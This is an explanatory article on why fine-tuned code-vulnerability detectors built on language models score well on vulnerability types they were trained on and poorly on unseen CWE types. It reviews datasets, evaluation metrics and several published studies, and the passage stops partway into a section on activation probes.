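# Why fine-tuned code-vulnerability detectors do well on the vulnerability types they were trained on and fail on others

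## What is a fine-tuned vulnerability detector, and what is an unseen type?

A vulnerability detector is a program that takes source code and reports whether it contains a security flaw. Older detectors rely on rules that experts write by hand. Since about 2020, researchers have also built detectors from language models. They start with a model, called the backbone, that has learned the patterns of code from a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of vulnerable and safe code. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reviews 227 studies of such systems from January 2020 to June 2025, nearly half of them from 2024.

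A fine-tuned detector often scores well on code held out from the dataset it was trained on, but its score is often much lower on types of vulnerability that were absent from the training data. The size of the drop and the reasons for it depend partly on what counts as a "type" and on what the training rewards.

### One function, one flaw, one fix

This short C function returns entry number `i` of an array that holds `count` entries:

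```c
int read_item(int *items, int count, int i) {
    if (i < count)
        return items[i];
    return -1;
}
```

The `if` rejects an index past the end of the array but lets a negative one through. A caller who passes −5 gets whatever sits in memory five places before the array, which could be part of a password or an encryption key. The repair adds one condition:

```c
    if (i >= 0 && i < count)
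```

The function is a trimmed variant of an example in *CWE-125*, the entry for out-of-bounds reads in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains the CWE as a public catalogue of flaw types. Each type has a CWE number, whereas a CVE number identifies one known flaw in one product, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library.

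*LLMs in Software Security* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines detection as a yes-or-no classification of code, with 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe. Some detectors instead pick a vulnerability type from a list, so the right output for `read_item` is "CWE-125". Kaniewski and colleagues counted 156 studies that use the yes-or-no form, 90 that name the type, and 27 that check for one type at a time. Some studies use more than one form.

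A yes-or-no detector usually computes a score between 0 and 1 and flags the code if the score reaches a decision threshold. Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the detector flags. If it flags 80 out of 100, recall is 80% and the other 20 are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of safe samples that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lower them, so neither means much without the other. Because most code is safe, even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. A false-positive rate of 5% there would mean 11,440 false alarms, well above the number of vulnerable functions.

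### Two designs and what training changes in them

The older design uses an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers summarising it. The classic choice is CodeBERT (2020), which has about 125 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. UniXcoder is also often used. LineVul (2022) is a detector built on CodeBERT. To make a detector, engineers replace the encoder's original output layer with a small classification layer, which maps the summary to a probability *p* that the function is vulnerable.

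In each training step, the model computes *p* for a labelled function. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is −log *p* if the label is "vulnerable" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is "safe". For a vulnerable function, a *p* of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a *p* of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, in the encoder as well as in the new layer.

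The newer design keeps a generative model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). In *Finetuning Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Shestov, Levichev and colleagues (2024) adapted WizardCoder, a 13-billion-parameter code model, to Java. They tried two training methods. In one, they appended YES or NO to each function and trained the model to predict the whole sequence, including the code. In the other, they computed the loss only on the final prediction, so only the YES or NO answer affected the updates.

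Shestov and colleagues didn't have the hardware to update all 13 billion of the model's parameters, so they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and learns a correction to it, so that the model computes with *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*. *B* and *A* are thin matrices, *r* (the rank) is their narrow dimension, and α is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096 and *r* is 8, *B* and *A* together hold 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. The researchers trained 25 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model and fewer than CodeBERT has.

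The two designs also differ in how much code they can take in. Detectors based on CodeBERT accept 512 tokens. For *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) collected vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel, keeping several functions together where a flaw spans them. Only 30.6% of their samples from before 2025 fit within CodeBERT's limit. Their detectors are LoRA versions of three generative models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. CodeBERT and WizardCoder are old by the standards of late 2026, so results on them are better evidence about fine-tuning as a method than about what language models can now do.

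Ordinary yes-or-no training gives neither design an explanation of the flaw. The label on `read_item` does not identify the missing lower bound. Training reinforces the use of any feature that lowers the loss, which could be the missing check, a variable name or a project's coding style. If a detector names the type through a classification layer with 91 outputs, it cannot name a 92nd type, whereas a generative model can at least print any CWE number.

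### The CWE tree

MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) puts the number of weaknesses in CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, at 956. A research view called CWE-1000 arranges them in a hierarchy under ten very broad "pillars". Below the pillars come classes, then bases, then variants, each more specific than the last. Here is part of the branch that holds the flaw in `read_item`:

```
CWE-664  Improper control of a resource through its lifetime (pillar)
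  CWE-118  Incorrect access of an indexable resource (class)
    CWE-119  Operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer (class)
      CWE-125  Out-of-bounds read (base)
        CWE-126  Buffer over-read (variant)
        CWE-127  Buffer under-read (variant)
      CWE-787  Out-of-bounds write (base)
```

If an experimenter trains a detector on out-of-bounds reads and tests it on out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787), the writes are an unseen type, even though they are similar to the reads. Changing `return items[i]` to `items[i] = value` turns a read into a write, but the missing check and the repair are the same.

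In SQL injection (CWE-89), a program pastes text from a user into a database command without neutralising the special characters, so the database can execute part of that text as a command. Unlike CWE-125, this need not involve an array or index, and the fix is to quote the input or pass it separately from the command. MITRE's *CWE-89* classes SQL injection as a base weakness, the same level as CWE-125, but GCVE's *CWE 89*, a record in a European vulnerability database, places it under CWE-943, which belongs to the pillar for improper neutralisation.

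Zibaeirad and Vieira measure this kind of nearness by counting the steps from one type up to the closest ancestor it shares with the other, and then down to the other. CWE-125 and CWE-787 are two steps apart, through CWE-119. CWE-125 and CWE-89 share no pillar, but they are eight steps apart if one joins the ten pillars at an artificial root. So "unseen" is a matter of degree, and a result on unseen types means little without knowing how far those types were from the ones in the training data.

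But the tree is only a rough guide to how similar two pieces of code look. The examples in MITRE's *CWE-787* include a program that writes a fourth number into an array with room for three, and an encoding routine that reserves four characters of output for each character of input, when an ampersand needs five. Both are out-of-bounds writes, but a detector could easily catch the first and miss the second, even in a test with no unseen types.

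Dataset labels can also make it unclear whether a type is unseen. On its *CWE-119* page, MITRE discourages using that broad class to label real flaws, yet it is one of only two type labels in VulDeePecker, a widely used dataset from 2018. A detector trained on that dataset may have processed many out-of-bounds writes without the label CWE-787 ever appearing. One flaw can also fall under several CWE numbers. On the page for CWE-125, MITRE discusses the array example behind `read_item` and cites CWE-839 (no check for a minimum), CWE-129 (improper validation of an index) and CWE-127. Anyone holding out a type therefore has to decide whether to hold out its parents, children and usual causes too.

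A vulnerability type is "unseen" if it is absent from the fine-tuning data. The backbone's original training data almost certainly included out-of-bounds writes and SQL injection, both in code and in articles about security, so when a detector fails on an unseen type, it fails despite that earlier exposure.

### New type, or new something else?

Test code can also differ from training code in other ways, which tend to occur together. It may come from a new dataset, with its own rules for choosing and labelling samples, or from a new project, with unfamiliar names, helper functions and coding habits. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) cites the earlier study behind the DiverseVul dataset, in which models had trouble generalising to projects outside their training data. The programming language may also be new, since twelve of the twenty datasets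 that Kaniewski and colleagues compare in detail contain only C or C++.

Test code can also differ from training code in date. Ding and colleagues split PrimeVul chronologically, because a random split lets a detector train on later code and be tested on earlier code. Zibaeirad and Vieira kept the project fixed and varied the date. In their Linux samples, 628 concern vulnerabilities from 2024 or earlier, and 206 concern vulnerabilities from 2025. Even with the project fixed, the types differ between the two groups, since the older group covers 74 types and the newer group 19.

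A less careful test can change more than the vulnerability type. If a detector trained on C functions from PrimeVul does badly on SQL injection in PHP web applications, the dataset, the projects and the language have changed along with the type, and we can't tell from the score alone which of these changes caused the poor result.

Transfer can also fail between tasks. "Cross-task" here means transfer either from one vulnerability type to another or between detecting a flaw, recognising its patch and naming it. Zibaeirad and Vieira test all of these abilities. In their set-up, a model would have to output "vulnerable" for the original `read_item` and "safe" for the repaired version. In a targeted variant, the prompt includes a hint to check for CWE-125. To test naming, they give the model the vulnerable code and ask it to rank candidate CWE numbers. Doing well at one task doesn't guarantee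 doing well at another. For example, a detector that outputs "vulnerable" for everything detects every flaw but also mislabels all the patched code.

### The main training sets

Six datasets recur in this research. The figures below are those of Kaniewski and colleagues for the published releases.

| Dataset | Year | Where the labels come from | Size | Vulnerable | CWE types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
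| Juliet (C/C++) | 2017 | Test cases written with known flaws | 64,099 files | not given | 118 |
| VDISC (also called Draper) | 2018 | Mainly static-analysis tools | 1,274,366 functions | 6.5% | 4 |
| Devign | 2019 | Security fixes that researchers checked by hand | 48,687 functions | 48.0% | no type labels |
| BigVul | 2020 | Code changes linked to CVE entries | 264,919 functions | 4.5% | 91 |
| PrimeVul | 2024 | Four older datasets, merged and relabelled | 235,768 functions | 2.9% | 140 |
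| MegaVul | 2024 | Code changes linked to CVE entries | 353,873 functions | 5.1% | 176 |

Researchers may train on different versions of the same dataset. Zibaeirad and Vieira used about 27,000 functions from Devign, as well as the LineVul dataset, a version of BigVul with 189,000 functions. They count five vulnerability types in VDISC.

Some of these differences affect what "unseen" can mean. Devign has no type labels, so nobody can tell from them which types a detector trained on it has seen. PrimeVul incorporates BigVul, so a detector trained on one and tested on the other is only partly tested on new data. Kaniewski and colleagues found that in datasets of real-world code, the 25 most common types typically supply about 80% of the labels, and many of the rest have only one or two examples. A high type count can therefore be misleading, because a type can count as seen when the dataset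 has only one example of it. Hundreds of other types appear in none of the datasets, and many of the existing labels are wrong.

### Overfitting, in two senses

A model overfits when it learns patterns in its training data that do not hold for new data. In the simplest case it memorises samples, which helps it classify those functions but no others. The usual check is to test the model on held-back samples, but this fails if the test set contains copies of training functions. After standardising the formatting, Ding and colleagues found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul, and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes, another common dataset, exactly matched a training function. They removed all such copies from PrimeVul.

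A detector can also learn a pattern that is real but holds only for some vulnerability types. Suppose that fine-tuning on out-of-bounds reads teaches a model to flag any array index that lacks a lower bound. This rule is more than a memorised sample, because it works on new functions in new projects, and it probably carries over to many out-of-bounds writes. But it is useless against SQL injection. The detector would still score well on held-back samples from the same dataset, even if none were copies of training samples, because they cover the same types as the training data. The weakness shows up only in a test on a type that was left out of the fine-tuning data.

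## How can the gap between seen and unseen types be measured?

To measure the gap, an experimenter needs a detector that has never trained on certain vulnerability types. Published detectors rarely qualify, because their training sets cover dozens of types at once, so the experimenter usually has to train one for the purpose. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the types to hold out.
2. Remove them from the training data, along with their close relatives in the CWE tree.
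3. Fine-tune the detector on what remains.
4. Set the decision threshold using held-back samples of the seen types only.
5. Run the detector on seen and unseen types, and report recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) for each type.

### Holding out a type

When the held-out type is the out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), a careful experimenter removes from the training data every type within a chosen number of steps of it on the CWE tree, and reports that number with the result. If only the samples labelled CWE-787 were removed, out-of-bounds reads and samples with the broad label CWE-119 would remain, and the test would measure transfer to a closely related type.

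Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SecPI*, where they trained models to write secure code rather than detect flaws. They grouped related types by hand into an injection cluster of 27 types and a memory-safety cluster of 15, then trained on one cluster and tested on the other. The memory-safety cluster includes integer overflow (CWE-190) and infinite loops (CWE-835), which are under different pillars of the CWE tree from buffer errors. They also dropped any training problem with CWE numbers from both clusters.

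Wrong labels can leave samples of a held-out vulnerability type in the training data. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) compared the CWE labels in three common datasets with those in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known flaws. The labels agreed for 75% of samples in PrimeVul, 71% in BigVul and 43% in DiverseVul. Filtering by the datasets' original labels would therefore miss some samples of the held-out type.

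An experimenter who removes a vulnerability type from the training data also needs to remove the patched versions of that code. If the vulnerable out-of-bounds writes are removed but their patched versions stay, the detector sees code typical of that type only with the label "safe". That could push its recall on the type below that of a detector that had never seen such code. Removing types also shrinks the training set, which can weaken the detector on every type. To check for this, the experimenter can train a second detector on the full training set minus the same number of randomly chosen samples.

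### Why one overall score hides the gap

In an invented example, a detector has a recall of 0.90 on seen types and 0.30 on unseen types. The test set holds 1,000 vulnerable samples, 950 of seen types and 50 of unseen types. The detector flags 855 of the seen types and 15 of the unseen types, so its overall recall is 0.87, which looks fine. With 500 samples each of seen and unseen types, the same detector would flag 450 and 150, and its overall recall would be 0.60.

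Real test sets tend to be lopsided too. In the test data of *VulInstruct* (2025), which presents a method for giving language models written security specifications, the 31 most common of the 62 types account for 91.7% of the vulnerable samples. A detector that missed every flaw of the other 31 types would lose at most 8.3 points of overall recall. Those types are rare rather than unseen, but the same calculation applies to unseen types.

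Recall for each type avoids the problem, and it can be calculated even for a yes-or-no detector because the type comes from the test sample's label. The false-positive rate is harder to split by type, since safe code has no vulnerability type. Some benchmarks include safe programs written to accompany each type. With real code, an experimenter can use the patched version of the vulnerable code. A safe function picked at random from a project can count only towards an overall rate.

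### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

The invented detector flags code when its score reaches 0.5. Here is what might happen at lower thresholds, again with made-up figures:

| Threshold | Recall, seen types | Recall, unseen types | FPR | False alarms per 10,000 safe functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 6,000 |

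Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 shrinks the recall gap between seen and unseen types from 60 points to 14, but the model itself has not changed, and it now flags most safe code. Reporting only recall could make this look like a solution. A fair comparison of two detectors, or of one detector on two sets of types, therefore holds the false-positive rate fixed.

Ding and colleagues built this rule into a measure called the Vulnerability Detection Score, which is the share of flaws a detector misses when its threshold keeps the false-positive rate at or below 0.5%. A CodeBERT detector they trained and tested on BigVul missed 82% of the flaws at that limit. The figure is from 2024 and is now out of date, but the limit is still sensible for a tool that has to scan a large codebase.

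The threshold has to be set on seen types because a user has no labelled samples of unanticipated types. But a threshold that gives a 5% false-alarm rate on code related to seen types may give 20% on code related to unseen ones, so the experimenter should report the actual rate on unseen types. It also helps to reset the threshold so that the rate on unseen types is 5% too, and to measure recall again. If recall rises sharply, the detector's scores did separate flawed code from safe code, but the threshold was wrong for those types. If recall stays low, the scores carry little information about the flaws. This second measurement is only a diagnosis, since it uses labels that a user would not have.

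Some generative detectors output only yes or no. If the experimenter can access the model's token probabilities, the probability of "yes" can serve as a score. Otherwise, the detector has a single recall and a single false-positive rate, with no threshold to adjust. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the recall is then a rough substitute for comparing detectors at a fixed false-positive rate. The result is 1 for a perfect detector and, on average, 0 for one that flags code at random, however often it does so.

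### Were the unseen types harder from the start?

Low recall on unseen types may have little to do with the training data. If the seen types are mostly missing bounds checks and the held-out type is a race condition, in which a flaw appears only when two threads run in an unlucky order, almost any detector will do worse on the held-out type. To find out, the experimenter runs the untuned backbone on the same samples and takes a difference of differences:

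```
effect of training on the gap =
    (tuned − untuned, on seen types)
  − (tuned − untuned, on unseen types)
```

Suppose the invented detector's backbone has a recall of 0.50 on the seen types and 0.25 on the unseen ones, at the same false-positive rate of 5%. Fine-tuning's effect on the gap is then (0.90 − 0.50) − (0.30 − 0.25) = 0.35. The gap was 25 points before fine-tuning, which added the other 35 of the 60 points.

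There is a real example in work by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, on about 3,100 C and C++ samples from Juliet. Then they tested it on 2,740 Java programs from the OWASP Benchmark, a public test suite for security tools. Of the eleven types in the Java test, six were in the training data and five were not. Giving each type equal weight, their figures average out as follows:

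| | Recall, untuned | Recall, tuned | FPR, untuned | FPR, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six seen types | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Five unseen types | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.91 |

Fine-tuning did not make the model noticeably better at telling flawed code from safe code on either seen or unseen types. Recall minus FPR stayed at 0.10 on the seen types and rose from 0.04 to 0.06 on the unseen ones. The tuned model's recall was no lower on unseen types than on seen ones, whereas the untuned model's was 26 points lower. By the formula above, fine-tuning changed the gap in recall by −29 points, which on its own would suggest that training mainly helped with the types it left out. But false alarms on those types also rose by 30 points.

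Two of the five unseen types account for nearly all of the change. On insecure cookies (CWE-614), recall rose from 0.083 to 0.972 and the false-positive rate from 0 to 0.807. Results for trust-boundary violations (CWE-501), in which a program mixes trusted and untrusted data, changed similarly. The experiment changed the programming language and dataset as well as the vulnerability types, and three of the six "seen" types had only six training samples each. It is therefore more useful for showing why the control matters than for measuring the size of the gap.

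An untuned CodeBERT cannot serve as a control, because its new classification layer starts with random weights. Instead, researchers can train a second detector on data that includes the held-out type, then test both detectors on the same samples of that type. Any difference between their scores then can't be due to one detector getting harder samples. This method also works for generative models, but it requires an extra training run for each type or group of types.

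### Why F1 misleads, and what DFI adds

Many studies report neither recall nor the false-positive rate as their main result, but a score called F1. It combines recall with precision, the share of flagged samples that really are vulnerable:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

F1 can rank a useless detector above a useful one. On a test set that is half vulnerable and half safe, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.667. A detector that finds half of the flaws and raises false alarms on 5% of the safe code has a precision of 0.91 but an F1 of only 0.645.

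When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a larger set of about 70,700 samples, the model flagged every one of the Java programs as vulnerable, yet its F1 was 0.681, compared with 0.653 for the untuned model.

F1 is even less suited to comparing types, because it depends on the share of a type's samples that are vulnerable. In the same study, one version of the model flagged every sample of two types and scored 0.600 on XPath injection (CWE-643) and 0.794 on trust-boundary violations. On a set like PrimeVul, where about 3% of the functions are vulnerable, flagging everything would give an F1 below 0.06.

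Zibaeirad and Vieira use a measure that shows which way a detector errs. Their Directional Failure Index (DFI) is the accuracy on vulnerable code minus the accuracy on safe code, in percentage points:

```
DFI = recall − (1 − FPR)
```

A negative value means that the detector is more prone to missing flaws than to raising false alarms, and a positive value means the reverse. At a threshold of 0.5, the invented detector has a DFI of 90 − 95 = −5 on seen types and 30 − 95 = −65 on unseen ones. At a threshold of 0.1, its DFI on unseen types is 85 − 40 = +45. If one study reports missed flaws on unseen types and another reports many false alarms, they could both be describing the same detector at different thresholds.

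Overall accuracy can hide this completely. In Zibaeirad and Vieira's tests, two untuned models were both right about 50% of the time, but one had a DFI of +94.8 and the other had a DFI of −85.5. DFI has to be read alongside accuracy, because a perfect detector and a coin toss both score zero. If a test has equal numbers of vulnerable and safe samples, recall is accuracy plus half the DFI, and the false-positive rate is the error rate (100 minus accuracy) plus half the DFI. For the first model, recall and the false-positive rate are both about 97%.

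How often a model gives a verdict also matters. Zibaeirad and Vieira count a missing verdict as an error on both kinds of code, so a model that rarely answers has a DFI close to zero. The same rule can make an untuned backbone look worse than it is. Fine-tuning can then seem to teach the model about flaws when it has only taught it to answer in the right format.

### Scoring a flaw together with its fix

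A detector might flag out-of-bounds writes merely because the code contains an array index. Ordinary safe samples may not expose this flaw, because many of them contain no arrays. The patched version of a vulnerable function will expose it, because that version contains the same array and differs only in the added check.

Ding and colleagues therefore collected 5,480 vulnerable–patched pairs in which the two versions share at least 80% of their text. They score each pair as a unit, with four possible outcomes:

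| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Patched version |
|---|---|---|
| P-C (correct) | flagged | not flagged |
| P-V (both "vulnerable") | flagged | flagged |
| P-B (both "benign") | not flagged | not flagged |
| P-R (reversed) | not flagged | flagged |

Recall on the pairs is P-C plus P-V, and the false-positive rate on the patched code is P-V plus P-R, so recall minus the false-positive rate is P-C minus P-R. A detector that flags code at random gets as many pairs reversed (P-R) as correct (P-C), however often it flags, so P-C means little until P-R is subtracted. When Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, on PrimeVul, it classified 97% of all test functions correctly. Of the 564 test pairs, it got 13 (2.3%) correct and 7 (1.2%) reversed, and it called both versions safe in 88%. That result is from 2024 and the model is old, but researchers still score pairs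 this way, as *VulInstruct* does.

Pairs are especially useful for unseen types. Suppose that a detector trained on out-of-bounds reads has a recall of 0.80 on out-of-bounds writes. If most of its hits are P-C, it has carried over something about the missing check, but if most are P-V, it has carried over a tendency to flag array code. The false-positive rate is usually higher on patched code than on ordinary code because patched functions are among the hardest safe samples to classify, so the 0.5% limit should not be applied to them.

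### How many samples does each type need?

Splitting a test set by type leaves few samples in each part. *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a benchmark of 250 C programs, averaging 42 lines, that security experts wrote by hand. It covers 25 types, with six vulnerable programs and four safe ones for each.

Lassoued, Mbarek and colleagues (2026), in *VulnScout-C*, used it to test a small detector for C code. The detector has 693 million parameters, about half of which are active for any one input. Their recall figures for the 25 types take only five values:

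| Recall | Hits out of six | Number of types |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 9 |
| 83.3% | 5 | 8 |
| 66.7% | 4 | 4 |
| 50.0% | 3 | 2 |
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 |

A single program changes recall by 17 points. The per-type hits total 120 out of 150, but the detector flagged 129 of the vulnerable programs, so the per-type figures probably count only the flaws that it also assigned to the right type.

A confidence interval shows how little six samples can establish. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for proportions from small samples. With *n* samples, an observed proportion *p* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from the lower to the upper value of:

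```
( p + z²/2n  ±  z × √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

For five hits in six, the interval is 44% to 97%. It is 61% to 100% for six out of six and 10% to 70% for two out of six, so even the best and worst types in the table have overlapping intervals. The four safe programs for each type are even less informative. A detector that raises no false alarms on them could have a true false-positive rate of up to 49%.

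Chance alone would also make measured recall vary widely between types. If the detector's true recall were 80% on all 25 types, we would expect measured recall to be 50% or below for two or three types and 100% for six or seven. The actual counts are four and nine. It would therefore be rash to single out the type with the lowest recall and explain why the detector cannot handle it.

Larger samples narrow the interval, but slowly. Li and colleagues set the number of vulnerable samples in their own benchmark at 50 for each type. Detecting 42 of those 50 gives an interval of 71% to 92% for recall. Estimating a recall near 50% to within ten points either way takes about 90 samples.

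Another option is to pool types into groups, as long as the grouping comes from the training data and not from the results. Lassoued and colleagues name five types that are sparse or absent in the other datasets they used alongside their own: reachable assertions, uncontrolled recursion, infinite loops, untrusted pointers, and freeing a pointer that is not at the start of its buffer. These five include the four lowest-scoring types in the table. The five together have 16 hits out of 30 (53%, interval 36% to 70%), while the other twenty have 104 out of 120 (87%, interval 79% to 92%).

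That difference is too large to explain by small samples, but it is not a gap between seen and unseen types, because all 25 types were in the training data. Each had at least 974 samples in the dataset that Lassoued and colleagues generated. There is also no untuned control, so those five types may just be harder.

Leaving their own dataset out of the training cut accuracy from 79.6% to 28.0%, which they attribute mainly to the missing types. But a detector that called every CASTLE program safe would get 40% right, so something else probably went wrong too, perhaps because the remaining training data looked so different from the short programs in the test.

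Two more features of this test would make a detector look better than it is. Lassoued and colleagues chose the final version of their detector by its score on CASTLE, so the benchmark was no longer a fully independent test. Dubniczky and colleagues had warned that developers could tune their tools to a fixed set of programs in this way. Their summary score for the benchmark also gives five points for any correct finding and up to five more if the flaw's type ranks high on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. A detector can therefore lose half as many points for missing a flaw of an unlisted type as for missing one at the top of the list, and unlisted types often have the least training data.

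## How does a detector trained on one type do on the others?

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained each of nine detectors, including LineVul and one built on CodeBERT, on one group of vulnerability types at a time and tested it on the other groups. All nine detectors are now outdated, so the result suggests something about fine-tuning but doesn't show how well current tools perform.

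### Five groups of types

The researchers used a version of BigVul with 188,636 functions and sorted its types by root cause:

| Group | Samples, including safe ones | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 37,291 | Out-of-bounds reads and writes |
| Value error | 15,126 | Integer overflow, division by zero |
| Resource error | 33,748 | Freeing memory twice, failing to close a resource |
| Input validation error | 25,514 | SQL injection, unsafe format strings |
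| Privilege escalation | 32,749 | Missing permission checks |

The researchers trained five versions of each detector, each on one group, plus a combined version on all five. They left out two of the nine detectors, and some versions of a third, because these gave the same answer for every test function.

For most of the other detectors, F1 was much lower on the other groups than on the group they were trained on. Steenhoek and colleagues plotted the scores but didn't report the numbers, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. LineVul was the exception, as its versions trained on other groups scored higher on value errors than the version trained on value errors did. This may be because value errors are the smallest group, and the other versions had 1.7 to 2.5 times as much training data. LineVul could also have learned some feature that distinguishes vulnerable functions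 of every type in BigVul.

The low scores are also hard to interpret. Safe functions in this dataset carry a CWE label too, and they make up at least 92% of the samples in the five groups. Moving a detector to a new group therefore changed the safe code as well as the flaws, so a drop in F1 could come from more missed flaws, more false alarms or both. The projects may have changed too. In a separate experiment on the same dataset, Steenhoek and colleagues found that testing on unseen projects lowered F1 by 0.11 on average and by 0.32 in the worst case.

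### Specialists in a single type

In *From Generalist to Specialist*, Al Atiiq, Gehrmann and colleagues (2024) treated each CWE number as a separate vulnerability type. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small generative model that is now outdated, on a mixture of DiverseVul and two similar datasets. They trained each specialist classifier on vulnerable functions of one type and an equal number of randomly chosen safe functions. They also trained a general classifier on vulnerable functions of every type and an equal number of safe ones.

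The researchers tested each specialist against the general classifier on 92 to 150 vulnerable functions of the specialist's own type and as many safe ones:

| Type | F1, specialist | F1, general | Recall, specialist | Recall, general | FPR, specialist | FPR, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 0.887 | 0.822 | 91% | 91% | 15% | 30% |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 0.870 | 0.830 | 91% | 89% | 18% | 25% |
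| Buffer errors (CWE-119) | 0.848 | 0.759 | 86% | 83% | 17% | 35% |
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 0.784 | 0.789 | 76% | 87% | 18% | 33% |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 0.846 | 0.739 | 84% | 78% | 14% | 34% |

Averaged over the five types, the specialists' recall was 86%, barely higher than the general classifier's 85%. Their advantage came from raising about half as many false alarms.

Al Atiiq and colleagues also computed the Vulnerability Detection Score, with a 20% limit on the false-positive rate. But they seem not to have adjusted the decision thresholds to meet that limit, so the general classifier got the worst possible score on every type for exceeding it. The specialists' lead on four of the five types doesn't depend on the limit, because they had higher recall and a lower false-positive rate, and raising the general classifier's threshold could only have lowered its recall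 further. On input validation, the general classifier had higher recall but also a higher false-positive rate, so the better choice depends on how many false alarms a user will accept.

The general classifier's figures are somewhat uncertain, because it flagged 1,270 of the 1,488 vulnerable test functions in one test and 1,151 of the same functions in another. In the second test, its false-positive rate on 29,559 safe functions was 24%. The specialists' advantage may therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

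### The same specialists on other types

A specialist could do well on its own type and still be useless, or even quite good, on everything else. To find out, Al Atiiq and colleagues ran all five specialists on the full test set and counted the flaws that each one flagged, by type. Dividing by the number of test samples gives the recall for each type:

| Trained on | Reads | Writes | Buffer errors | Input validation | Use after free | All types but its own | FPR |
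|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds reads | **91%** | 39% | 38% | 18% | 14% | 27% | 15% |
| Out-of-bounds writes | 63% | **91%** | 67% | 46% | ≤18% | 44% | 26% |
| Buffer errors | 25% | 35% | **86%** | 38% | ≤15% | 32% | 16% |
| Input validation | 40% | 33% | 36% | **76%** | 14% | 33% | 13% |
| Use after free | 18% | ≤10% | 23% | 18% | **84%** | 21% | 15% |

(The researchers listed only the ten types that each specialist flagged most often, so some entries are upper limits.)

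Each column shows how different specialists did on the same functions, so harder samples can't explain the differences within it. The specialist in use after free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released, caught 84% of those flaws. The specialist in out-of-bounds reads caught 14% of them. Both had a false-positive rate of 15%, so the out-of-bounds specialist flagged use-after-free flaws about as often as it flagged safe code. This is much better evidence of a gap between types than the 2022 experiment, because the backbone, the datasets and the safe test functions all stayed the same.

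Detection partly carried over between similar types. The detector trained on out-of-bounds reads flagged 39% of out-of-bounds writes, which are only two steps away on the CWE tree. That was well above its rate on safe code, but it still missed most of the writes. But distance on the tree predicted transfer poorly. The detector trained on input-validation flaws caught more out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) than the one trained on buffer errors (CWE-119), even though CWE-119 is the parent of CWE-125. "Improper input validation" is a broad label that could cover an unchecked array index, and many of DiverseVul's type labels are unreliable.

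The way the researchers split the data probably exaggerates the gap. They removed exact copies and then split the functions of each type at random. If one security fix changed several functions, some could end up in the training set and others in the test set, all with the same CWE label. This would help a detector more on the type it was trained on than on the others.

The random safe functions also made the task easier. A specialist in use after free can avoid many false alarms by ignoring code that never frees memory. Al Atiiq and colleagues trained another classifier on all five types and tested it on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, which cover more than those five types. It labelled both versions correctly in 2.8% of pairs and both wrongly in 2.1%, and it flagged both as vulnerable in 65%. So high recall on a familiar type doesn't show that a detector recognises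 the flaw itself.

*You Only Train Once* (2025) reports an even worse result for a classifier trained on failures to release resources (CWE-772). On improper privilege management (CWE-269), it had a recall of 8.2%, a precision of 3.9% and an accuracy of 55.3%. These figures imply that it flagged about 36% of the safe functions, so it was more likely to flag safe code than flawed code. This result covers only one pair of distant types, and the safe samples, as well as the flaws, differed between training and testing.

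Newer evidence looks less bleak but comes from a different method. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) describes probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Researchers trained the probes on four vulnerability types, then measured how often a probe scored the vulnerable version of a piece of code higher than the patched one. This measure uses no decision threshold, and guessing would give 50%.

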